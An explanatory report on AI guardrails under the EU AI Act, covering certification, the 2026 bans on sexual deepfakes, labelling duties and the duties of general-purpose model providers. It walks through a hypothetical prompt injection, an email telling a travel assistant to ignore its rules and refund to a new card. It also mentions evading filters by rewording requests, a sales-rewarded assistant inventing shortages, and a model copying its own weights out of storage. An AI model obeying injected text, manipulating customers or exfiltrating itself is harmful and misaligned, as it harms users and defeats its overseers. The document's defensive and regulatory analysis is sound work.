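# Guardrails under the EU AI Act and their place in certifiable AI management systems

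## What guardrails are, and how EU law and certification work

A guardrail is a technical control around an artificial intelligence (AI) model that checks, blocks, changes or logs the model's inputs, outputs or actions while it runs. Examples include a filter that stops a request for bomb-making instructions and a cap on what a shopping assistant can spend without a person's approval. In the European Union (EU), such controls have legal significance because of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The EU chose binding rules, whereas regulators elsewhere mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. Separately from the law, an organisation can seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI. Neither a good filter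 nor a certificate is enough to show that an organisation complies with the Act.

### How a guardrail handles one request

*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, describes a typical guardrail as sitting between the model and the user. It inspects outputs, and optionally inputs, and blocks or modifies whatever breaks a documented policy. In a hypothetical example, a travel company runs a chat assistant on a language model licensed from another firm. The assistant can look up bookings and issue refunds. A customer asks it to cancel a flight and pastes in an email. A line far down in the email tells the assistant to ignore its rules and refund the full fare to a new card. Security researchers call this kind of planted command a prompt injection.

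The message first goes through an input check. The simplest is a pattern match against forbidden strings, which is fast and gives the same result every time but misses new phrasings. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, handles paraphrase better. It can return a probability that the message breaks the policy, and the company chooses the threshold above which the software blocks the message. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes two ways to obtain a classifier. A company can ask a general language model whether the message is harmful, or it can use a specially trained model such as Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma. The general model is quicker to set up but tends to take more time and computing power per message, and an attacker can evade it by splitting a malicious request into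 harmless-looking steps. Some designs add more stages after the input check. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a framework for small language models, for example, sorts each request by intent and retrieves reference material before the final check of the answer.

If the message passes, the software adds it to the system prompt, the company's standing instructions to discuss only travel and to treat pasted text as information, never as a command. This stage is the least binding because nothing outside the model enforces the instructions.

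Suppose the injected line works and the model produces a call to the refund tool. Ordinary program code then checks that call against fixed limits. It allows refunds only to the card that paid, and holds any sum above €300 for an employee to review. Nothing in the email can change that code. An output check reads the draft reply before the customer sees it, and can block it or remove part of it, such as another passenger's details. The software also logs the message, the classifier's score, the attempted refund and the result, so that staff can later find what the live checks missed. Because the log contains private conversations, it creates a privacy risk.

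Because the card does not match, the software stops the refund and passes the case to a person. Human reviewers may be better at ambiguous cases, according to the Frontier Model Forum, but they are slow and hard to scale, and they see users' data.

A company can buy most of these parts. *Beyond Training* lists products including Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, which lets customers set thresholds, and an OpenAI toolkit with input, output and tool guardrails and human approval steps. Anthropic enforces its rules on its own servers, and the survey calls this enforcement opaque. This leaves the customer with a working control but little evidence about it, which becomes awkward when an auditor or authority asks for that evidence.

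Unlike these stages, safety training alters the model itself. Developers fine-tune a model on examples of refusals, or use reinforcement learning to favour the answers that human or AI graders prefer. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so every copy of the model includes the training. The travel company's refund limit applies only to its own system, and a second firm building on the same model needs its own limit. Developers add runtime layers because fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo safety training, and a reworded request can get round it.

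Linear probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations as it runs. They belong with the runtime controls because they don't change those activations, though the case looks borderline. Researchers use the term "guardrail" more loosely. When *Beyond Training* reports that fine-tuning can disable "safety guardrails", the phrase includes refusals trained into the model. This looser usage makes it less clear which company holds the control, which matters in law.

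### Whom the Act binds

The Act assigns duties by role, object and risk. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, defines the main roles. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Most obligations fall on providers, according to the law firm Freshfields. The travel company is both a provider and a deployer, because it had the assistant built under its own name and uses it. If a hotel chain rented the assistant for its own guests, the hotel chain would be a deployer. The Act covers providers anywhere that sell into the Union, as well as providers and deployers outside the Union whose system's output is used there. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the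 AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the scope article with the latest changes.

Duties under the AI Act apply to either a model or a system. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. An AI system is the working product, including its interface, tools and guardrails. The firm that licenses the language model to the travel company therefore has duties for the model, such as documentation and a copyright policy, while the travel company has duties for the assistant. Providers of models with systemic risk, broadly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models on record, have extra duties.

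A system's risk class depends mostly on its use. Article 5 bans some practices outright. The heaviest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. The second is safety components or products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Article 50 adds transparency duties, so a chatbot must tell people that they are dealing with AI. Other systems face few requirements beyond Article 4, under which providers and deployers take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The travel assistant falls under Article 50. If the company used the same model to rank job applicants, that second system would be high-risk.

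The AI Act covers firms that sell guardrails for high-risk systems as suppliers of tools or components. Under Article 25(4), the supplier and the provider of the high-risk system must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This duty does not apply to suppliers who publish a component under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A provider that uses an open-source filter will therefore usually have to work out the filter's limits without the supplier's help.

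### Dates

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed the AI Act's timetable. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started. According to its preamble, the change was needed because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the dates now in force.

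| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties in Article 50; Commission enforcement of the model duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on sexual deepfakes without consent and child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
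| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products |

Machinery is now an exception to the last row. The Omnibus moved it to a part of Annex I where the high-risk rules do not apply directly, and the Commission is to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If such a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design stays the same. The law firm Cooley presents 2030 as the deadline for all high-risk systems intended for public authorities, but the Act sets that deadline in a paragraph about systems already on the market, so it probably applies only to those.

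For general-purpose models, the duties applied for a year before enforcement began. During that year the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, held talks with the makers of the most advanced models, which the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. These dialogues remain the Office's preferred tool, but since 2 August 2026 it can also demand information or access to a model, require measures against a risk, impose fines, and have a model withdrawn. The Office also supervises AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities supervise most other systems, including the travel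 assistant.

### Fines

Article 99, as amended (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*), sets maximum fines by type of breach. For a company, the maximum is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | €35 million or 7% |
| Listed duties of providers, deployers and others, including high-risk and transparency duties | €15 million or 3% |
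| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Breaches by providers of general-purpose models (Article 101) | €15 million or 3% |

A group with a turnover of €2 billion risks fines of up to €140 million for a banned practice and €60 million for a breach of its high-risk duties. For small and medium-sized enterprises the lower figure applies, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million faces at most €700,000 for a banned practice. The Omnibus extended this relief to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies, but not for banned practices. The law firm CMS puts the separate ceilings for EU institutions at €1.5 million for banned practices and €750,000 for other breaches. The Commission imposes the fines in the last row, which require intent or negligence under the European Commission's *Article 101*.

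Guardrails can affect the size of a fine. When an authority sets a fine under Article 99, it considers how far the company was responsible, given the technical and organisational measures it had taken. A company whose filter failed should therefore have a better case for a lower fine than a company that had no filter, though the article sets no fixed reduction.

### What the legal text requires

The Act does not define "guardrail", although Article 3 defines dozens of other terms. The 2026 Omnibus uses the word once, in recital 12 of its preamble. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but create no duties. Recital 12 explains the new bans on sexual material, and its list of possible safeguards includes "runtime prompt guardrails" and, separately, refusal training. The binding provision, Article 5(1a), refers only to "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards".

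Most of the Act's technical duties prescribe a result, often with an adjective such as "appropriate" or "adequate", and leave the means to the company. A provider can therefore replace an ageing filter with a better one without waiting for the law to change, but it cannot tell from the statute whether its filter is good enough. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for what counts as "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art" mitigation, though these are scholarly proposals and not legally binding. Technical standards are the official way to specify what the duties require.

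### Standards, certificates and conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard that turns legal requirements into technical specifications. The European Commission requests it, and recognised standards bodies write it, mainly CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act. The Commission's Q&A *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes* lists ten areas in which it has requested standards for high-risk systems, including risk management, logging, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity.

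Such a standard gains special legal effect only after the Commission has reviewed it against the Act and cited it in the Official Journal of the European Union. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat its system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A provider may also prove compliance without following the standard. Codes of practice, which are voluntary, give no such presumption.

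A management-system standard applies to an organisation rather than a product. It covers matters such as who is responsible for what, how the organisation assesses risks and chooses controls, and how it checks its own work and corrects mistakes. ISO/IEC 42001 is the management-system standard for AI. An outside certification body issues a certificate to state that its auditors examined the management system, within a stated scope, and found that it met the standard. The auditors check whether the organisation runs its controls as the standard requires, but they do not have to measure how many harmful messages a filter catches.

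An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not replace the Act's conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself, but biometric systems can require a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. The European Commission considers the ISO standard's goals and definitions out of line with the quality management system that the Act requires of providers of high-risk systems, so it asked for a separate European standard, EN 18286.

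Suppose the travel company builds its tool for ranking job applicants and launches it in January 2028. A filter successfully removes applicants' ages and photographs before the model sees them, and the company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whose scope includes the tool. The launch is still unlawful if nobody has carried out the conformity assessment. A competitor with no certificate can legally sell a similar tool if it has met the Act's requirements and can prove it.

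## Rules on banned outputs and on labelling AI-generated content

Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that generate certain sexual material, and Article 50 requires companies to disclose when a conversation partner or a piece of content is artificial. New parts of both articles began to apply on 2 December 2026. Under the new part of Article 5, whether a provider may offer a general image generator in the EU can depend on how good its safeguards are.

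### What the 2026 bans cover

Nudification apps turn an ordinary portrait into a realistic nude picture without the person's consent. They had been spreading for years, but public attention was widest in early 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, generated countless sexual deepfakes, including some of children, as Köver reports in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026). In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council added two points to Article 5's list of banned practices.

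Point (ba) bans selling, putting into service or using an AI system that generates realistic images, videos, audio or similar material depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or depicting the person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Recital 12 of the Omnibus explains that "realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body, so a believable picture of a real person counts even if the scene around them is absurd. The recital excludes cartoons, physically impossible bodies, pictures of people who do not exist, and pictures in which no intimate parts are visible and nothing sexually explicit happens. A clothing shop can therefore run a virtual try-on tool if the tool exposes nothing or the person has explicitly agreed. Article 5(1b) also excludes edits to existing intimate pictures that do not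 increase the exposure or change the sexual activity, such as adjusting the brightness.

Point (bb) bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, as a 2011 directive defines it. Consent makes no difference, and the exemption for minor edits does not apply. Recital 11 makes clear that the concern includes wholly synthetic material. The only exception is a "without right" defence under national law. According to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026), this lets member states protect conduct with, for example, a medical or scientific purpose.

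The travel company's assistant produces only text, so point (ba) does not affect it. That would change if the company added a feature that places a customer's photograph in a beach scene. The feature would produce realistic pictures of identifiable people in very little clothing, so the company, as the provider, would have to work through the test below before launch.

### The test for providers

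Article 5(1a) sets out two grounds on which offering a system is illegal. The first is that generating the banned material is the system's intended purpose. Under the Act's definitions, that purpose depends on the provider's own instructions, advertising and technical documentation. An app that advertises undressing strangers in photographs meets this ground however good its other filters are. Under Recital 12, providers may still offer tools that make intimate pictures of consenting adults, but they should have reliable means of collecting and proving the consent of the person depicted. A tick-box saying "I have permission" would hardly be enough, because the user may not be the person in the picture.

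The second ground is aimed at products with some other purpose, and it has three elements. The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions must make the banned output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Users must be able to reach that outcome without significant technical modification. The system must also lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the output and to correct observed or reported misuse. The article joins these elements with "and", so all three are necessary, although Radel-Cormann describes missing safeguards as a further ground for the ban. For example, a program that only sharpens scanned documents does not need a nudity filter.

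The amended article does not define "foreseeable" or "reproducible". Sexual misuse of a tool that edits photographs of people is foreseeable, given the news coverage in 2026. "Reproducible" presumably means that users can get the result again by similar means. On that reading, a single image that nobody can recreate should not count, but a result from a prompt that works one time in twenty probably would, since a user can try twenty times.

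The ban applies to putting a system on the market or into service. Under Recital 12, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. A laboratory may therefore build a model that could produce the banned material, but it needs safeguards before offering a system built on that model to the public.

### What counts as reasonable and adequate

Recital 12 lists measures that a provider could take:

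- cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse;
- careful design of prompts, and checks on what comes out;
- "runtime prompt guardrails";
- classifiers and filters for content;
- limits on use, and ways of detecting abuse;
- notice and action, a procedure by which people report material and the company deals with it.

The items on the list are options. Only some of them are runtime guardrails, and notice and action needs staff. The text does not require providers to use a runtime guardrail or guarantee that one alone will be enough.

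According to the recital, the measures should be "reasonable for the specific AI system", so what the duty requires depends on the product. It is reasonable to expect a website operator to inspect every picture before it reaches the user, but a developer whose software runs on other people's computers cannot do this.

To be adequate under the recital, measures must align with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce in each specific case the likelihood" of the banned output. The first condition becomes stricter as technology improves. A keyword filter that was acceptable in 2023 is unlikely to meet it in 2026, when classifiers can recognise a paraphrased request. To meet the second condition, a provider needs records showing what it tested, with which kinds of misuse, and how often the safeguards failed.

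Both conditions cover known and foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable attempts to bypass the safeguards without significant technical modification. The provider therefore has to plan for users who reword a request or switch languages, since neither modifies the system.

The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while the recital also accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, and neither gives a numerical threshold. If users make 100,000 banned requests in a month and a filter stops 99.9% of them, 100 images still get through. That might well be sufficient under the recital's wording, but it might not be under a strict reading of the article, which is the binding text. The more plausible reading is that "reliably" does not mean "always", because no current safeguard could meet that standard and the clause about reasonable measures would then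 be pointless.

A provider whose filter worked well at launch can still break the rule if it ignores problems that appear later. When someone reports that a certain phrasing gets past the filter, the provider has to investigate and take adequate corrective measures. For providers that keep effective control over a system, for instance through a web interface, recital 12 suggests ways to track and report misuse within the limits of EU privacy and data protection law. Logs help with this, but they will contain sensitive requests and sometimes pictures of victims, so the provider also has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

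To gather evidence for point (bb) that a system does not generate child sexual abuse material, testers may have to try to make it do so, and producing that material is normally a crime. Recital 13 lists red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and evaluation of compliance with the ban among the activities that a "without right" defence can protect. But the defence must exist in national law, so a provider with testers in several countries should check each country's rules before testing. Testing for point (ba) is simpler, since testers can use pictures of adults who have consented.

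### The narrower rule for deployers

A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of generating the banned material. An advertising agency that makes shoe advertisements with an unfiltered image generator does not breach Article 5, even though the generator's provider may be in breach. If the generator unexpectedly produces a nude picture of a real person, the agency is still not in breach, because recital 12 excludes accidental generation. If an employee deliberately gets round a well-designed filter to make such a picture for the agency, the agency has broken the ban, though the provider may have complied with it.

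A deployer therefore has no duty under Article 5 to install a filter of its own. It may still want one, since a filter and its log help show that an image was accidental, and the filter can stop an employee from generating a banned image.

The ban on use applies to deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A private individual who makes a fake nude of an acquaintance at home is therefore probably outside Article 5. Criminal law and national remedies for violations of privacy, dignity and the right to one's image may still apply, as Recitals 15 and 16 indicate. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) goes further than the text when it states that the ban on use "bites at every level of the chain", including anyone who uses a nudification app.

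### Two applications of the provider test

A company might run a general image generator on its own website, where users type a description or upload a photograph to edit. The company advertises it for posters and holiday cards, so producing the banned material is not its intended purpose. But the generator can edit photographs of real people, which makes misuse foreseeable, and users need no technical skill to attempt it. If the system repeatedly produces the banned output, whether the ban applies to the company depends only on its safeguards.

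The company controls every stage, so an authority can reasonably expect a lot of it. The company can screen requests, check finished pictures, suspend accounts and fix a weakness for all users on the same day. Checking finished pictures is particularly useful because it works even when the request was innocently worded. But the check cannot establish whether the person depicted has consented, and it may not establish whether a face belongs to a real person. Many companies will avoid both questions by blocking all realistic nudity. That goes further than the law requires and will stop some lawful uses, such as medical illustration, but it is much easier to test and defend.

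The Act exempts many open-source AI systems, but not those that fall under Article 5 or Article 50. A developer that publishes an image model under an open-source licence, together with the software needed to run it, therefore cannot rely on the exemption if the system falls under either article. If the developer publishes only the model's weights, it may be unclear whether it has released a system, which matters because Article 5 bans systems and the Act treats models separately. Recital 12 mentions open-source releases in connection with corrective measures, so lawmakers clearly expected the ban to reach at least some of them.

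Once people have downloaded the model, the developer cannot monitor its use or add a new filter. Data cleaning and refusal training therefore matter more, because their effects are part of the downloaded weights. A filter packaged with the software counts for less if users can turn it off in the settings, since turning it off is hardly a "significant technical modification". Retraining the model on new pictures looks more like one, but the text sets no threshold. Lawyers could argue either way about whether retraining qualifies if a few hours on a home computer are enough to undo the developer's safety training.

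The duty to correct misuse is lighter for such releases, since corrective measures have to be reasonable given the system's release and distribution strategy. The developer could publish a repaired version, withdraw the old one from its own download page and warn users. It could not recall copies people already have, and a court seems unlikely to demand that.

Köver writes that anyone who removes the safeguards from an open model becomes liable for the altered system as a new development. AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation, had asked for such a rule while the law was under negotiation. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) argued that liability should lie with whoever removed the protection and misused the model. Neither Article 5 nor recital 12 states this rule explicitly, but much of it follows from the general definitions, because a company that alters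 a model and offers the resulting system under its own name is itself a provider. This does not automatically clear the original developer, whose own safeguards still have to pass the test.

### Whether the test is workable

The best argument for the test is that the simpler alternatives are worse. A ban limited to systems with an abusive purpose would miss general chatbots, including Grok, whose owners never need to advertise the abuse. A ban on every system capable of producing the material could remove most image generators from the market. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann supported a rule that depends on safeguards for this reason. They pointed out that nobody can guarantee a safeguard will never be bypassed, and wanted the law to spare systems whose safeguards take considerable effort to bypass. The European Parliament and Council make a similar case in recital 14, describing the bans as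 "closely tailored" because providers of general systems need only take reasonable and adequate measures.

The test is also easy to apply in extreme cases. A nudification app fails because of its purpose, and a photo editor with no safeguards fails on the second ground. A company with layered controls, test records and a quick response to complaints has a good case that it complies.

The objections are serious for cases between those extremes. A provider risks the highest tier of fines over the meaning of "adequate", "reliably" and "significant". The state of the art is also a difficult benchmark when the leading products have weaknesses. Köver notes that companies such as OpenAI and Google block requests for nude pictures of people, but that users can get round those blocks. A smaller company would take a risk by only matching them, because recital 12 requires a demonstrable reduction as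 well as alignment with the state of the art, so a weakness that the whole industry shares is not automatically an excuse.

The European Commission published draft guidelines only on the day the bans began to apply, and invited comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Companies therefore had to adapt their products before they had a draft to work from. The final guidelines could settle some open questions, for instance with worked examples of significant modification. Until then, a cautious provider would do best to check its systems against the stricter wording of the article. On balance, the test looks workable for companies that host their own systems, but much less settled for open releases.

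The bans may be harder to enforce than to interpret. According to Köver, national authorities are responsible for enforcing them, and the AI Office coordinates. In Germany the authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which reportedly received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties. The European Commission, however, names the AI Office as an enforcer alongside the national authorities, with its own complaint tool for the systems it oversees. People can also go directly to court.

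Many of the worst services may ignore all of these rules. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with such material. For 22 members, they found "gateway" pages that placed links to nudification tools beside the person's biography or portrait. They argue that most of the harm occurs on small and often offshore sites, and they want the rules to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open models too. The Commission has started with the platforms through which people reach these services. On 2 December, it asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to limit the spread of nudification apps, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on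 online platforms.

### Harmful manipulation and the other older bans

The bans in force since February 2025 are structured differently. Article 5(1)(a), for example, has no clause about reasonable and adequate safeguards. It prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour, so that the person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. If a system manipulated people in this way, the provider cannot answer a complaint simply by showing that it had a good filter.

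The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are the main official interpretation of these bans. They are not binding, but authorities and courts are likely to find them persuasive, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. Under the guidelines, providers have to consider the design of the whole product as well as the text of single answers. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the guidelines treat dark patterns (interfaces that steer people into choices against their interests) as an example of a manipulative or deceptive technique when they are likely to cause significant harm. There should also be a plausible or reasonably likely causal link between the technique and the distortion of behaviour.

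The travel company could meet this problem if it rewarded its assistant for completed sales and the assistant learned to invent shortages. An output check can compare a claim such as "only one seat left" with the booking database and block it if it is false. The check would do little against pressure that builds up over a long conversation in which every message is true. Staff would have to review whole conversations to find that pressure, and change what the company rewards to reduce it. A false shortage on a cheap flight would be unlikely to cause harm serious enough for Article 5 to apply, though consumer law might.

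An output filter helps even less with bans such as the one on social scoring. Social scoring is illegal because of how an organisation rates people and then treats them. A filter could block a request to produce a score, but the organisation has to decide not to run such a scheme.

Under the guidelines, the transparency duties to label deepfakes and to tell people they are dealing with an AI apply in addition to the ban on deception, which Privacy World describes as much narrower in scope. A chatbot that discloses it is an AI can still manipulate a customer, and labelling a fake nude picture of a real person does not make the picture legal.

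### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* sets out the four duties in Article 50 according to which companies they apply to. The first applies to providers of systems that interact directly with people. They must design these systems so that users are clearly informed, at the latest at the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person.

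For the travel company, a fixed notice above the chat window is the simplest solution. A system prompt instruction to admit to being an AI would be weaker, because the model might not follow it and many customers would never ask. An output-stage control can put the notice before the first reply and block any later reply in which the assistant claims to be human. On a telephone line, the company would need a spoken notice, and somebody would have to check that callers hear it before the conversation starts.

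### Marking generated content

The second duty, in Article 50(2), applies to providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text. They must mark the output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect that it is artificial. The solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, and providers may take account of the type of content, the cost and the state of the art (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The duty does not apply where the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied, or where the law authorises the use in criminal investigations.

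A provider can attach the mark as metadata, which is information stored with the file, or work a faint pattern, called a watermark, into the content itself. Metadata can carry precise details, but it disappears when someone takes a screenshot. A watermark may survive that, though heavy editing can damage it. Short texts are the hardest to watermark because they leave little room for a hidden pattern. The article's wording covers the travel assistant's replies, since they are synthetic text, so how well the provider must mark them depends largely on what is "technically feasible".

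An output-stage control suits this duty well. It can add the mark, run a detector on the finished file and block the file if the detector finds no mark. It should run last, because resizing or compressing an image after the check may destroy the mark. The control cannot protect the mark once the user has the file, so the mark's survival then depends on the technique the provider chose. Other people also need shared formats and available detectors to read it.

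The grace period for systems already on the market before August 2026 ended on 2 December and applied only to the machine-readable marks required by Article 50(2). It did not postpone the visible labels that deployers must provide, which had been due since August. Stanciuc describes 2 December as the date from which AI-generated content must carry a label even on older systems, but this is accurate only for the machine-readable marks.

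### Duties of deployers under Article 50

Deployers have the two remaining duties. They must inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, which sorts people by bodily features such as the face. They must also disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Deepfakes in clearly artistic or satirical works, which Stanciuc mentions as an exception, must still be disclosed, but in a way that does not spoil the work.

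AI-written text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. According to Greenberg Traurig, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 read this exception narrowly and require substantive editorial oversight with clear accountability, not just a quick human check. A newspaper cannot meet that condition by having a second AI model review the first one's articles.

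The Commission has published free icons for visible labels, one for fully AI-generated content and one for human work that AI has altered. Stanciuc notes that the labelling duty is mandatory but using these icons is optional. Software can apply such a label automatically, but it would also label much content that doesn't need one, such as an ordinary illustration of a dragon, which is not a deepfake.

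| Duty in Article 50 | Who has it | What an output-stage control can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI (paragraph 1) | Provider | Insert a notice; block claims to be human | Design a notice that people see or hear in time |
| Machine-readable marking (paragraph 2) | Provider | Add the mark and check it before release | Choose a mark that survives copying and that others can read |
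| Inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation (paragraph 3) | Deployer | Very little | Tell the people concerned, for example with a sign at the entrance |
| Disclose deepfakes and some public-interest text (paragraph 4) | Deployer | Add a visible label by default | Judge which content needs one; take editorial responsibility |

### The transparency code and guidelines

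The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content gives companies more detail on marking and labelling. Its first draft appeared in December 2025, according to the legal news site Mondaq, and the second on 5 March 2026. The Commission prepared guidelines on Article 50 in parallel. Like the code, they are not binding, but the law firm Covington points out that they cover the whole article, including duties the code leaves out. The guidelines are therefore the better starting point for a company that only runs a customer chatbot. Jarovsky lists both documents among the official resources for compliance, along with three studies of marking and detection techniques.

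Under the Omnibus, the Commission now assesses whether following such a code is adequate to ensure compliance with the marking duty in paragraph 2 and the disclosure duty in paragraph 4. If it finds the code inadequate, it may set binding common rules in an implementing act. Even a code found adequate gives no presumption of conformity, as the European Parliament and Council state in recital 41. A provider that follows the code has a documented method and a reasonable argument that it complies, but an authority can still ask for an explanation if the provider's system produces unmarked images.

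## Duties of companies that supply general-purpose models

The travel company licenses its language model from another firm, and the AI Act gives that firm duties of its own. Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

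Many of the largest providers use the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and its chapter on safety and security to Article 55.

### Documentation and copyright

Article 53 gives model providers four duties. A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless they have systemic risk.

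A guardrail does not fulfil either documentation duty. The Code's standard form includes the model's size, licence, intended uses, training data and energy use. None of the main categories that the Future of Life Institute lists is about runtime filters. The travel company should therefore ask its supplier what the hosted service screens for, because a filter built to stop questions about biological weapons will not catch a refund scam. Under the Code, the supplier has 14 days to answer a customer's request for the documentation, unless it has legitimate reasons for delay.

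Most of the copyright chapter is about collecting training data. Signatories' crawlers, the programs that gather web pages, must not bypass paywalls and must respect machine-readable refusals by website owners. An output filter does not help meet these requirements, because the copying happens before anyone uses the model.

Measure 1.4 is the exception, committing signatories to technical safeguards that make copyright-infringing output less likely. A provider could compare each draft answer with an index of protected works and block long word-for-word matches. This filter would work reasonably well for song lyrics, but less well for a close paraphrase or a drawing of a famous cartoon character, and it could not determine whether a short quotation is lawful. Removing duplicates from the training data also helps, since models are more likely to memorise text that appears in it many times.

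The safeguards must also work when other companies build the model into their products. A filter that runs only in the provider's own chatbot is not enough if customers can also reach the model through an API, which lets their software send it requests. Signatories must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or documentation, including for open-source models. A provider that follows the chapter in full may still have breached copyright law, and the national courts and the Court of Justice of the EU decide whether it has.

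### What Article 55 adds

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

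Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Guardrails contribute very unevenly to the duties in the two articles:

| Duty | Role of a guardrail | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53) | Supplies a little evidence | Test results can go into the file, but people have to write it |
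| Information for companies building on the model (Article 53) | Irrelevant to performing the duty | The provider can usefully describe its filters |
| Copyright policy (Article 53) | Performs a small part | It can block some infringing outputs, but has no effect on data collection |
| Summary of training content (Article 53) | Irrelevant | The summary describes training data only |
| Model evaluation (Article 55) | Supplies evidence | Testers compare the model with and without the filter |
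| Risk mitigation (Article 55) | Performs part of the duty | It blocks some dangerous requests and answers |
| Incident reporting (Article 55) | Supplies evidence | Logs help staff to reconstruct events |
| Cybersecurity (Article 55) | Performs a small part | It can limit what an AI agent does, but not secure a building or a server |

Guardrails are now relevant to the last row because the Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models themselves. One of the dangers it covers is a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. A guardrail that stops an agent from opening outside network connections helps to prevent this.

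### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

The Code requires signatories to complete a procedure for systemic risks before they place a model on the market. They first identify the risks, which must include these four: loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, they then gather information, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

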